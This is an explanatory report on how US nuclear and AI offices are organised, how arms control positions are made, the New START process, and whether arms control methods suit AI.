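# How the US government is organised to handle AI in nuclear policy

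## Who is responsible for nuclear weapons, and who for AI

The United States has built nuclear weapons since 1945, and the offices responsible for them have had eight decades to settle their roles. Most of its offices for artificial intelligence are less than ten years old. The two groups work under different laws, hire different kinds of people, and usually have no reason to work together. Their work overlaps when software helps to judge whether a missile attack is under way, when a commercial chatbot is found to contain information about bomb design, or when American diplomats ask China to promise that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. Who decides in such cases depends on how the country controls its nuclear forces, which duties each office holds, and how disputes between offices are settled.

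### How the United States controls its nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by convincing a rival that the damage from retaliation would outweigh anything it could gain. The threat is credible only if some weapons would survive a first strike and an order to use them would get through. The United States spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers so that some would survive. It relies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to get the order through. NC3 consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a president, let the president consult and decide, and carry orders to the forces.

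Officials usually divide the work of NC3 into five functions. The system has to detect an attack and identify what kind it is, plan strikes and revise the plans, let the president confer with advisers, pass on the president's orders, and keep track of the forces from day to day.

In a missile attack, most of this would happen within half an hour, because a missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to arrive and one from a submarine near the coast takes less. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines within a minute or so, and ground radars would later track the warheads. Duty officers would judge whether the warning was real and open a conference call with the president. By then the president may have ten minutes or less to decide. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a case with the strike options. To give an order, the president would confirm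 his identity with a code from a card. A command centre would then turn the order into a short encoded message, which launch crews would check against their own codes.

Only the president can order nuclear use. This "sole authority" rests on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief and on practice since Harry Truman. The president need not consult anyone. The secretary of war and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can advise, and an officer must refuse a plainly illegal order, but none of them has a veto. The rules that require two people to act together apply further down, to crews and custodians, to guard against unauthorised use. The president would have a few minutes to decide and would depend almost entirely on what other people and machines had prepared.

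Decision support is software that sorts information or suggests options for a person who then decides. Examples include a program that compares a heat signature with past launches and reports a 90 per cent likelihood of a missile, and one that ranks strike options. A program that sent the launch message itself once the likelihood passed some threshold would be making the decision. US law draws the line at that last step, referring to "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. This line is clear enough on paper, but it doesn't help much when a president has six minutes to decide and a single assessment from a model that nobody on the call can check. The president still makes the decision in law, though the software may have largely determined it.

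### The offices on the nuclear side

Two departments share responsibility for nuclear weapons. The Department of War (the executive branch's name for the Department of Defense since 2025, though statutes still use the old name) is responsible for delivering the weapons and guarding those in the field. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, designs, monitors, refurbishes and dismantles the warheads. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes how policy becomes a war plan. The president issues a directive, and the secretary of war turns it into more detailed guidance. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command that operates US nuclear forces, then uses that guidance to write the operational plans. US European Command, which manages the weapons deployed in Europe,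 is not part of STRATCOM.

Several Pentagon offices share responsibility for nuclear weapons. The under secretary for policy drafts the guidance. An assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence, whose title also covers chemical and biological defence, follows nuclear policy and programmes. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment oversees purchases of missiles, aircraft and much of the NC3 equipment. The Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reviews plans and runs the command centre that would send a launch order. The defence and energy departments coordinate work on warheads through the Nuclear Weapons Council, which Congress created.

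The nuclear side has mature procedures, such as the annual assessment of the stockpile. According to the National Academies, the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) assess the safety, reliability and performance of each type of weapon every year, and the commander of STRATCOM assesses its military effectiveness. They must also state whether any problem calls for an underground nuclear test. The secretaries of energy and defence must send these reports to the president unaltered, though they may add their own conclusions. This gives laboratory directors a legal route for reporting problems to the president.

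The State Department negotiates with other governments, and its under secretary for arms control and international security oversees treaties, strategic stability and nonproliferation through bureaus that the department merged in 2025. The intelligence agencies estimate what other countries' arsenals can do. The Department of Energy has its own intelligence office because its laboratories have knowledge that other agencies lack, for instance about how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon. The National Security Agency (NSA), known mainly for intercepting communications, also supplies code material for nuclear command.

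### The offices on the AI side

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) under voluntary agreements with their developers. It can make recommendations, but it cannot license a model or hold back its release.

Two White House offices are also involved. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, helped to write the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and mostly promotes the technology. The Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, had a large part in drafting a June 2026 executive order on frontier models. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis from its Center for China Analysis, the order sets up a classified process, run by national security agencies working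 with CAISI, to measure how well a model can attack computer systems and decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The order encourages developers of such models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Participation is voluntary, and because the order is mainly about cyber risks, it is poorly suited to a model that is bad at hacking but good at nuclear engineering.

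The Department of War's main AI office is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Since August 2025 it has reported to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer. It is therefore in a different reporting line from the officials who write nuclear guidance and from those who buy NC3 equipment.

In the table, Title 10 is the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces.

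| Office | Nuclear duty | AI duty | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Alone can order nuclear use | Sets federal AI policy by executive order | Constitution, Article II; Atomic Energy Act |
| National Security Council | Coordinates nuclear policy across departments | Coordinates AI policy that bears on national security | National Security Act of 1947; presidential memorandum of January 2025 |
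| War: policy | Drafts guidance for nuclear plans | Policy on autonomy in weapons | Title 10; department directives |
| War: nuclear deterrence | Follows nuclear policy and programmes for the secretary | No general AI duty | Title 10 |
| War: acquisition and sustainment | Oversees buying of delivery systems and NC3 equipment | Oversees buying of systems that may contain AI | Title 10 |
| War: research and engineering, with the Chief Digital and AI Office | No operational duty | Leads military adoption of AI | Title 10; secretary's orders |
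| Joint Staff | Reviews plans; runs the command centre for launch orders | Advises on military needs | Title 10 |
| STRATCOM | Operates forces; writes operational plans | States what nuclear forces need from AI | Title 10; Unified Command Plan, which the president signs |
| NNSA and its laboratories | Designs, maintains and dismantles warheads; works against proliferation | Classified assessment of models for nuclear risk | Atomic Energy Act; NNSA Act |
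| State | Negotiates on arms control and nonproliferation | Diplomacy on AI | Title 22 of the US Code; the president's foreign affairs powers |
| Intelligence agencies | Assess foreign arsenals; NSA supplies code material | Assess foreign AI; NSA helps to evaluate cyber capabilities | National Security Act; executive orders |
| CAISI (Commerce) | None of its own | Tests frontier models | Department decision; voluntary agreements; June 2026 order |
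| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Scientific advice | Promotes and coordinates AI policy | Statute of 1976 |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | None of its own | Cyber side of frontier models | Statute of 2021 |
| Super Intelligence Force | None announced | Coordinates agencies; reviews risks; recommends | Presidential announcement and charter, October 2026 |
| Committees of Congress | Authorise, fund and oversee; Senate consents to treaties | Authorise, fund and oversee | Constitution, Article I; rules of each chamber |

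Congress divides responsibility along similar lines. The two Armed Services committees write the annual defence authorisation act, which covers both the Department of War and NNSA's weapons work. Treaties go to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee oversee CAISI's parent agency, but not warheads. The appropriations committees fund all of this through separate subcommittees, and even the nuclear money is split between two bills, one for defence and one for energy and water. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the November 2026 elections produced Democratic majorities, so new chairs will take over in January 2027.

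### The National Security Council and its tiers

When departments disagree, the dispute goes to the National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947 to advise the president on combining domestic, foreign and military policy. Each new president reorganises it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025), which Donald Trump signed on his first day back in office, revoked Joe Biden's version and set out the council's present tiers.

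Most work starts in policy coordination committees, where assistant secretaries from the departments meet under a chair from the NSC staff. The next level up is the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials, followed by the cabinet-level Principals Committee, under the national security adviser. The Principals Committee acts by consensus, which the memorandum defines as every voting member present either choosing the same option or formally abstaining. A single formal objection sends the matter to the full council, which the president chairs. A member who disputes the minutes has three business days to complain in writing, and the White House chief of staff can hear an appeal.

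The forum for disputes has clear rules, but some offices can get into it more easily than others. The nuclear side has three seats, because the secretaries of state, defence and energy are all voting members of the council. The memorandum does not mention the secretary of commerce, to whom CAISI ultimately answers. *President Trump Changes National Security Council to Align with New Priorities*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, points out that Biden's memorandum did list Commerce. Trump's also leaves out the national cyber director and the head of the science office. The national security adviser may invite any of them, and probably would if the subject were a frontier model. But an invited official has no right to put an item on the agenda and no vote to escalate a dispute.

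The Committee on National Security Systems, a narrower forum, handles the security of sensitive government computers. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that a later memorandum re-established the committee, with a member of the NSC staff as chair and the secretary of war among its principals. The legal definition of a national security system includes systems for the command and control of military forces, so the committee's remit covers NC3 networks. It deals with whether an intruder could get into such a system, not with whether an AI model inside one gives sound advice.

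### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest body concerned with AI is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, adopted in an executive order of 29 September.) CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Clayton chairs the group, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. All four leaders trained as lawyers, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

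The Super Intelligence Force is a task force with a report to write. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) dates the 120-day window from that meeting, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. Michael is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the White House accord, the voluntary pledge that AI companies signed in September. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, as reported in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force reviews risks and recommends ways to strengthen the federal response under agencies' existing authorities. That account mentions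 no power to give orders to departments.

Nothing public assigns nuclear matters to the Super Intelligence Force. The Force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, which *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. "Dual-use applications" could include a model that helps someone build a nuclear bomb, and a reporting system for AI companies might well be the first to detect such a case. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, who has nuclear duties, is a member of the Force. But the accounts of its charter mention neither nuclear command nor arms control, and the White House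 has released little detail. On present evidence, the Force's role in nuclear policy is limited to cases where a commercial model reveals dangerous knowledge.

Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the administration's work on AI but has no vote on the NSC, which settles national security disputes. Under the 2025 memorandum, the director attends as a non-voting adviser, though direct access to the president may matter more than a vote.

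### The gap between expertise and authority

The Asia Society analysis, which predates the Force, gives the most developed account of what is wrong with this arrangement. It concerns the coming dialogue between the United States and China on AI safety, and its central idea is an "expertise-authority gap". Agencies that know how to evaluate frontier models tend to lack the power to act on what they find, and agencies with that power tend to lack the skill to evaluate the models. The analysis separates five functions: technical evaluation, national security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorisation. Some agency in Washington handles each function, but none handles all five.

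The evidence for the first half of the claim is good. CAISI has the government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models, but its standing was weak in 2026. The White House pushed out its new head, the researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the new executive order took effect. By law, the laboratory directors' assessments of the nuclear stockpile must reach the president unaltered. CAISI's findings may still circulate privately, but no comparable rule protects them.

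The second half of the claim, that the agencies with authority lack expertise, is weaker. According to the Asia Society analysis itself, NSA has considerable AI expertise and more bureaucratic weight than its rivals. The remaining objection is that security agencies are not built for routine model testing or regular contact with the companies. NNSA does not fit the claim well either. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk in a Top Secret setting, which is the government's only continuing practice of classified evaluation, according to the analysis. Commerce, whose testing centre has little power, used export control law in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so at least some of the authority the centre lacks sits in another office of the same department.

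It is also unclear how much the gap explains. The analysis calls its claim bounded and accepts that mistrust and rivalry between the two countries remain fundamental. Its main precedent is mixed evidence. American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with generalists from the NSC and the State Department leading the US side. Later that year Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries have reached. They did so without the integrated machinery that the analysis calls for. The Geneva channel did not outlast the change of president, however, and such machinery might have kept the talks going.

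The argument needs some adjustment for nuclear weapons. The people responsible for NC3 have ample authority and nuclear knowledge, but it is unclear whether they can judge a modern AI system. NNSA has the nuclear knowledge and a secure place to test commercial models that might help someone build a bomb, but it has no general power over what companies release. The State Department can speak for the country in diplomacy but must borrow both nuclear and AI expertise. A single remedy, such as more money for CAISI, would help with commercial models but do little for NC3.

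### Five questions for any arrangement

The questions below were devised for this report to judge whether a set of offices can handle a matter that involves both nuclear weapons and AI. No statute or agency uses them, although the second and third draw partly on the Asia Society's argument.

1. Is there a named owner? A law, order or directive has to give the matter to a particular official, so that a failure is that official's failure. A committee in which everyone has an interest does not count.
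2. Does the owner have the technical knowledge? It can employ the experts or have a standing right to call on them, as the Department of War can call on the weapons laboratories. For these problems the knowledge has to cover both nuclear operations and AI, and very few people have both.
3. Can it bind others? Control of a budget, a veto over a purchase, a licence or a military order would do. Power to recommend would not, which for now rules out the Super Intelligence Force.
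4. Is there a forum that settles disputes? The NSC is the obvious one. The harder part is whether the offices that know about the problem can get it onto the agenda, and whether someone's ruling ends the argument.
5. Does the arrangement survive a change of administration? A statute usually does. A presidential memorandum lasts until the next president signs another, which in January 2025 took less than a day.

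The importance of each question depends on the task, so the answers can't be added up into a score. During a missile warning, a great deal depends on whether the officers on the call understand the software, and it does not matter whether the procedure will outlast the president. When the US makes a pledge to a foreign government, the technical content may be a single sentence, and the other side mainly wants to know whether the next administration will keep the pledge.

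## How the government decides on arms control

Arms control means agreements or reciprocal commitments between states that limit weapons, their use or the risks they create. An American position on arms control usually starts as a proposal from one department, and many offices debate it before any foreign government sees it. This process developed during the Cold War to deal with missiles, submarines and bombers, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can count. It still works in much the same way, although the offices that run it have changed several times, most recently in 2025.

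### From a proposal to a negotiating position

Any department can propose an arms control measure, but under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the secretary of state prepares advice on arms control for the president and has "primary responsibility" for negotiations, subject to the president's direction. Other agencies must also keep the secretary informed when they draft budgets or bills for certain programmes. This duty covers anything related to nuclear armaments, and other weapons programmes that cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year. It also covers any technology with a potential military use that the agency or the secretary believes could significantly affect arms control. AI software for missile warning could fall into this last category. In principle, the State Department therefore already has a legal right to ask the Pentagon what it plans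 to buy.

The proposal goes first to one of the NSC's working committees, which works out what the country could safely give up. The Joint Staff and STRATCOM calculate whether a smaller force could still carry out the president's guidance. The weapons laboratories advise on whether a proposed inspection would reveal how a warhead works, and the intelligence agencies estimate how soon they would notice cheating. State Department diplomats judge what the other side might accept. Disputes that the committee can't settle go up through the NSC's tiers. The president settles any that remain and approves the whole position.

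Arms control depends on the NSC more than most subjects do. In March 2000, a roundtable discussed how different administrations had run the arms control process. The introduction to its proceedings, published by the University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2019), describes arms control as almost unique among security issues in needing the expertise of every major national security agency. The process often worked well, but it broke down when an issue was too contentious or when some of the players ignored the process. The best-known case of players ignoring it is the first round of strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, which ended in 1972. Gerard Smith led the official delegation while Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, bargained privately with the Soviet ambassador, sometimes without Smith's knowledge.

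The State Department's lawyers have to be satisfied before anyone negotiates. The rules are called the Circular 175 procedure, after the departmental circular of December 1955 in which they originated. As codified in the State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the department's manual, they require written approval from the secretary, or an officer acting for the secretary, before officials negotiate a treaty or other significant agreement. Officials need this approval even for exploratory discussions with the other government.

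The request for approval is a memorandum with a legal analysis and a draft text, if there is one. It sets out plans for consulting Congress and identifies any promised funding that is not in the budget. Every agency with a substantial interest has to clear it, so an objection from the Pentagon can hold it up or send the dispute back to the NSC. Negotiating and signing each require approval, but officials can request both in one memorandum.

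A Commerce Department order holds the department's staff to the same procedure as diplomats, so CAISI's model testers could not make a significant agreement with a Chinese laboratory on their own initiative.

The negotiators then receive written instructions. They may not present anything beyond those instructions as a US position, and they have to ask Washington for new ones when the other side makes an unexpected offer. A delegation normally includes people from State, the secretary of defence's office, the Joint Staff, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies. The process is slow, and it also means the Pentagon has seen every concession before the president signs and will find it hard to disown the agreement in front of the Senate.

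### Treaty, executive agreement or political commitment

The government also has to choose the legal form of an agreement. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The president can make other binding agreements, usually called executive agreements, under an existing treaty, an act of Congress or the president's own constitutional powers. The government can also make a political commitment, which has moral or political weight but is not legally binding.

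The State Department manual lists eight factors for choosing between a treaty and another binding agreement. They include past practice, the preference of Congress, how far the commitment or its risks affect the whole country, how long the agreement should last and how quickly the government needs it. Most leave a good deal of room for judgement.

In 1961, Congress restricted how the government can make arms control commitments. The rule, now section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, prohibits any action under a statute if that action would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the commitment is a treaty or Congress passes further legislation. The original wording covered any reduction or limit, and Congress added the phrase about military significance in 1994. Richard Nixon used the legislative route in 1972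 for an interim agreement that froze the number of strategic missile launchers for five years. Both houses approved it by joint resolution, which requires a simple majority in each.

The rule applies only to obligations, so a president can cut weapons voluntarily and invite a rival to do the same. George H. W. Bush did this in 1991 when he withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with cuts of his own. The rule also doesn't define military significance. A binding ban on a type of AI-guided missile would almost certainly need a treaty approved by the Senate or a statute. It is less clear whether a binding promise that a person will always make the decision to launch would need either, because it would restrict how the forces operate without removing any weapons.

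Political commitments get much lighter treatment than legally binding agreements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), a document is an international agreement only if the parties intend to be legally bound. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a major East-West settlement, is the standard example of a document that carried political weight but was not legally an agreement. Unilateral promises do not count as international agreements either.

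The government must now send Congress non-binding documents that are likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, or that the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees ask for. Documents concluded under the authorities of the Department of Defense, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt. The general outcomes of meetings between senior officials are also exempt in most instances, provided that the government publishes them within 30 days. The 2024 statement with China on human control of nuclear use came out of such a meeting. A president can therefore make a quick commitment on AI and nuclear weapons with little involvement from Congress, and the next president can abandon it as easily.

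### New START, 2009 to 2011

New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, went through the whole process. It replaced START, a 1991 treaty that expired in December 2009.

| Step | Who held it | Date and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev | Agreed to negotiate in April 2009; agreed ranges for the limits in July |
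| US position | NSC staff, with Gary Samore as White House arms control coordinator; deputies under Tom Donilon; principals under James Jones | 2009 to early 2010 |
| Negotiation | Rose Gottemoeller of State, with Ted Warner representing the secretary of defence | Mostly in Geneva, to April 2010 |
| Signature | Obama and Medvedev | Prague, 8 April 2010 |
| Submission to the Senate | Obama | 13 May 2010 |
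| Committee review | Senate Foreign Relations Committee, with John Kerry in the chair | Approved 14 to 4 in September 2010 |
| Consent | Full Senate | Approved 71 to 26 on 22 December 2010 |
| Entry into force | Hillary Clinton and Sergei Lavrov | 5 February 2011 |
| Verification | State's verification bureau; inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency | From 2011 |

The presidents set the direction before the experts argued over details. Gottemoeller later concluded from this that both sides in a negotiation need objectives defined at the highest level from the outset (NTI, *Rose Gottemoeller on her new book, Negotiating the New START Treaty*). In *The New START Treaty*, Gottemoeller (2010) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Warner was both Defence Secretary Robert Gates's representative in the delegation and one of her own deputies. The Pentagon's representative therefore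 also answered to the State Department's chief negotiator.

In *Opening Statement*, her testimony to the Foreign Relations Committee, Gottemoeller (2010) said the delegation included many people who had inspected Soviet and Russian bases under the earlier treaty. She credited the result to agencies that took part at every step from the start, naming State, Defense, the uniformed military and Energy. The Senate fight over her own treaty gave her reason to praise her colleagues. Still, the instructions did have to hold up through real disputes, and in January 2010 Jones flew to Moscow with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Mike Mullen, to help settle the remaining verification issues.

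Nearly everything the treaty did depended on counting weapons. Each country could have 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The negotiators had to decide what counted as a warhead. Gottemoeller explained that each side would declare the number of warheads on its missiles, and inspectors would check selected missiles against the declaration. Each bomber counted as one warhead. Neither side kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, but counting them as zero would have ignored their nuclear role. Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, which Gottemoeller (2010), in *Exploring the Many Facets of Deterrence*, compared to a licence plate. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year in each country.

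The Senate was the hardest stage for New START. The administration answered more than a thousand written questions, and General Kevin Chilton, the commander of STRATCOM, testified that the country would be safer with the treaty than without it. Seven former commanders of STRATCOM and its predecessor agreed. The vote was still closer than those on START, which senators approved by 93 to 6, and a 2002 treaty with Russia, which they approved by 95 to 0. According to the State Department's *Briefing on New START With the Russian Federation Via Teleconference* (2010), three senators did not vote, so New START needed 65 votes and got 71. Because a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, a minority can demand concessions in return for its votes, even ones that have little to do with the treaty. To win Republican support for New START, the administration promised about $85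 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.

Once a treaty is in force, the intelligence agencies monitor the other side, inspectors visit its sites, and the State Department's lawyers and technical staff judge whether a discrepancy amounts to a violation. The executive branch must also report to Congress on arms control, including a detailed assessment of whether the United States is keeping its own commitments and how each agency ensures that it does. Verification under New START worked until inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic. In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was not complying with the treaty because it refused to let inspections resume, and Russia suspended its participation the next month.

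New START expired in February 2026. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, his testimony as under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno (2026) pointed out that Biden had already used the only extension the treaty allowed. DiNanno would have opposed another one anyway. The treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and all of China's, and he argued that it had helped China to build up while its rivals were constrained. Verification could confirm that Russia was within the limits, but it could not extend those limits to other weapons as they became more important.

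### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and its successors

From September 1961 to 1999, arms control had its own agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Congress created at John F. Kennedy's request. Smith, who led the delegation that Kissinger bypassed, was its director. In a passage of the statute that has since been repealed but is still on govinfo, Congress reasoned that a central organisation with a legal duty was the best way to make arms control policy serve national security, and that it had to be placed where it could advise the president, the secretary of state and Congress. In other words, someone in the government should have the job of arguing for arms control even when the Pentagon and the diplomats had other priorities.

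The agency was small, and its influence depended on whether the president wanted its advice. After the Cold War, Congress merged it into the State Department. The change took effect on 1 April 1999, according to notes in the U.S. Code, though later accounts sometimes date it to the end of that year. The law transferred the director's duties to the secretary of state. It also repealed a section on coordinating agencies and resolving their policy differences, so that statute no longer provides a procedure for settling arms control disputes. These disputes go to the NSC, under rules that each president can rewrite.

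A new under secretary for arms control and international security was supposed to preserve some of ACDA's independence. According to Schwartz and Wier (2025), in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans*, the presidential decision behind the post was meant to make its holder a senior independent adviser to the president on nuclear issues, but this never really happened. Both men served as deputy assistant secretaries in this part of the department, and they describe a bureaucracy that puts relations with particular countries ahead of subjects such as nonproliferation. Presidents of both parties gave important negotiations to special envoys, some of whom ignored the experts. In fiscal year 2024 the under secretary also had the smallest staff of the comparable policy offices, and the next smallest was almost 50 per cent larger.

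The bureaus underneath have changed names so often that sources published in 2026 still get them wrong. Gottemoeller ran the Bureau of Verification, Compliance and Implementation while she negotiated New START. By December 2010, it was the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (Gottemoeller and Miller, 2010, *Remarks at New START Treaty Discussion at the Brookings Institution*). It later became the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability, which the Asia Society analysis of 2026 names as the natural place for arms control talks with China on AI. However, in July 2025 the department had merged that bureau with the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, under Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw.

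Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced the overhaul in April 2025. In *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, Kimball (2025) reported that it included a 15 per cent cut in the department's US-based staff. There are reasonable arguments for the merger. DiNanno told senators that the two bureaus had often been at odds, and Schwartz and Wier, who worried about the staff cuts, agreed that the line between the bureaus was hard to explain. Both bureaus had offices working on biological weapons, for example. Schwartz and Wier expected money and expertise to matter more than the number of assistant secretaries, and saw Russian and Chinese reluctance as the real obstacle to agreements.

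The under secretary also gained the bureaus for counterterrorism and for narcotics and law enforcement. DiNanno put the combined annual budget at $9.1 billion, nearly all of it foreign assistance. These additions could make the office harder to ignore inside the department, as Schwartz and Wier hoped, but they could equally leave the under secretary less time for nuclear weapons. DiNanno described arms control as only one part of his portfolio.

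The Bureau of Emerging Threats is also new. Rubio included it in the 2025 plan, and ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* reported its formal launch in March 2026. Computer Weekly identifies its head as Anny Vu, a career diplomat who reports to DiNanno. The bureau covers cyberspace, outer space, undersea cables and quantum computing as well as AI. DiNanno gave it the lead within the department for reducing AI-related threats to national security. He specifically mentioned promoting American AI security as an international standard and punishing adversaries who use AI maliciously.

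The Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation handles talks on strategic stability and on preventing unintended escalation, while the Bureau of Emerging Threats handles AI. In his testimony, DiNanno did not assign AI in nuclear command systems, where the two areas overlap, to either bureau. He supervises both and can assign it whenever he chooses. For now, the named official responsible is DiNanno himself, an under secretary who oversees five bureaus.

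The new bureau's position is also fragile. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, notes that no statute authorises the bureau and that it has little influence over other agencies. The institute, a think tank close to the administration, believes the bureau is smaller than the version planned in Trump's first term, which was to have 80 staff and a budget of $20.8 million. According to the Arms Control Association, congressional auditors found in 2020 that State had designed the earlier version without involving other agencies, which raised the risk of duplicated work.

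The NSC staff, which has to coordinate these offices, shrank sharply in 2025. In May, Rubio took over as acting national security adviser while remaining secretary of state, and the White House soon placed more than a hundred NSC staff on leave. Press reports at the time described plans to cut the staff from several hundred to around fifty policy officials, though the figures varied. A small staff can carry out a president's decision quickly, but it is less able to run a working committee for a year, check the Pentagon's calculations and draft instructions for a delegation, as New START required. Rubio's two jobs also put the head of the department that leads negotiations in the unusual position of chairing discussions when other departments objected to its proposals.

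### Whether arms control methods suit AI

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg think arms control for AI is misconceived. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a research group long sceptical of arms control, they call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. They regard AI as a general-purpose capability, closer to an industrial base than to a missile. The same model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help to design a protein, with no change that an inspector could see. Countries compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these can be inspected or capped.

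They add a political argument. China would sign an agreement and cheat, they say, while American courts and companies held the United States to its word. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements. Their alternative is for Washington and its allies to deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and access to cloud computing. (The authors disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section that contains the category-error argument, and that they edited it.)

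The point about counting is mostly right. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reach a similar view from the opposite political direction in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They want more arms control for military AI, but they accept that verification has always relied on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Their example comes from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nothing comparable exists for a neural network. Researchers can sometimes trace how a model produces an answer, but not well enough to give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

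Software is also easy to restore. A country that destroys a missile silo needs years of visible construction to replace it, but it can reinstall a program the night after the inspectors leave. Inspection could also expose weaknesses. To confirm that a warning system can't send a launch order by itself, an inspector would want to read the code and watch the system run, and that knowledge would show a rival how to fool it. The detector used on the SS-20 gave inspectors only the answer to a narrow question. Inspecting software would require a similarly limited test, and nobody has shown one that both sides would trust.

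Private ownership of AI complicates arms control but doesn't rule it out. Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies lead the development of AI. A president can't bring a company's model under an agreement just by signing the agreement. However, private factories are already subject to international inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. In 1998, Congress passed the law that made these inspections possible, as part of the same statute that abolished ACDA. Doing the same for AI would take new legislation and a long argument with industry over trade secrets.

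Dodge and Hochberg's argument also contains a tension. If the physical inputs to AI are concentrated enough for Washington to deny them to China, at least some are concentrated enough to track. Advanced chips have serial numbers, and only a few factories make them. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that controlling one's own exports is much easier than inspecting a rival's data centres. They also concede that the present controls have serious gaps, with Chinese buyers reaching restricted chips through intermediaries and cloud services. Such gaps weaken both their own policy and any treaty limit on computing power.

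Their argument is much weaker against commitments about conduct, which do not involve counting anything. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control in the strict sense, and recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation and do not require agreed limits. Governments agreed to many such measures during the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, without restricting the size of either navy. In 1988 they agreed to notify each other before test launches of long-range missiles. A promise that a person will decide on any use of nuclear weapons is also a confidence-building measure. Neither government would have to define AI, open its laboratories or say how many models it has.

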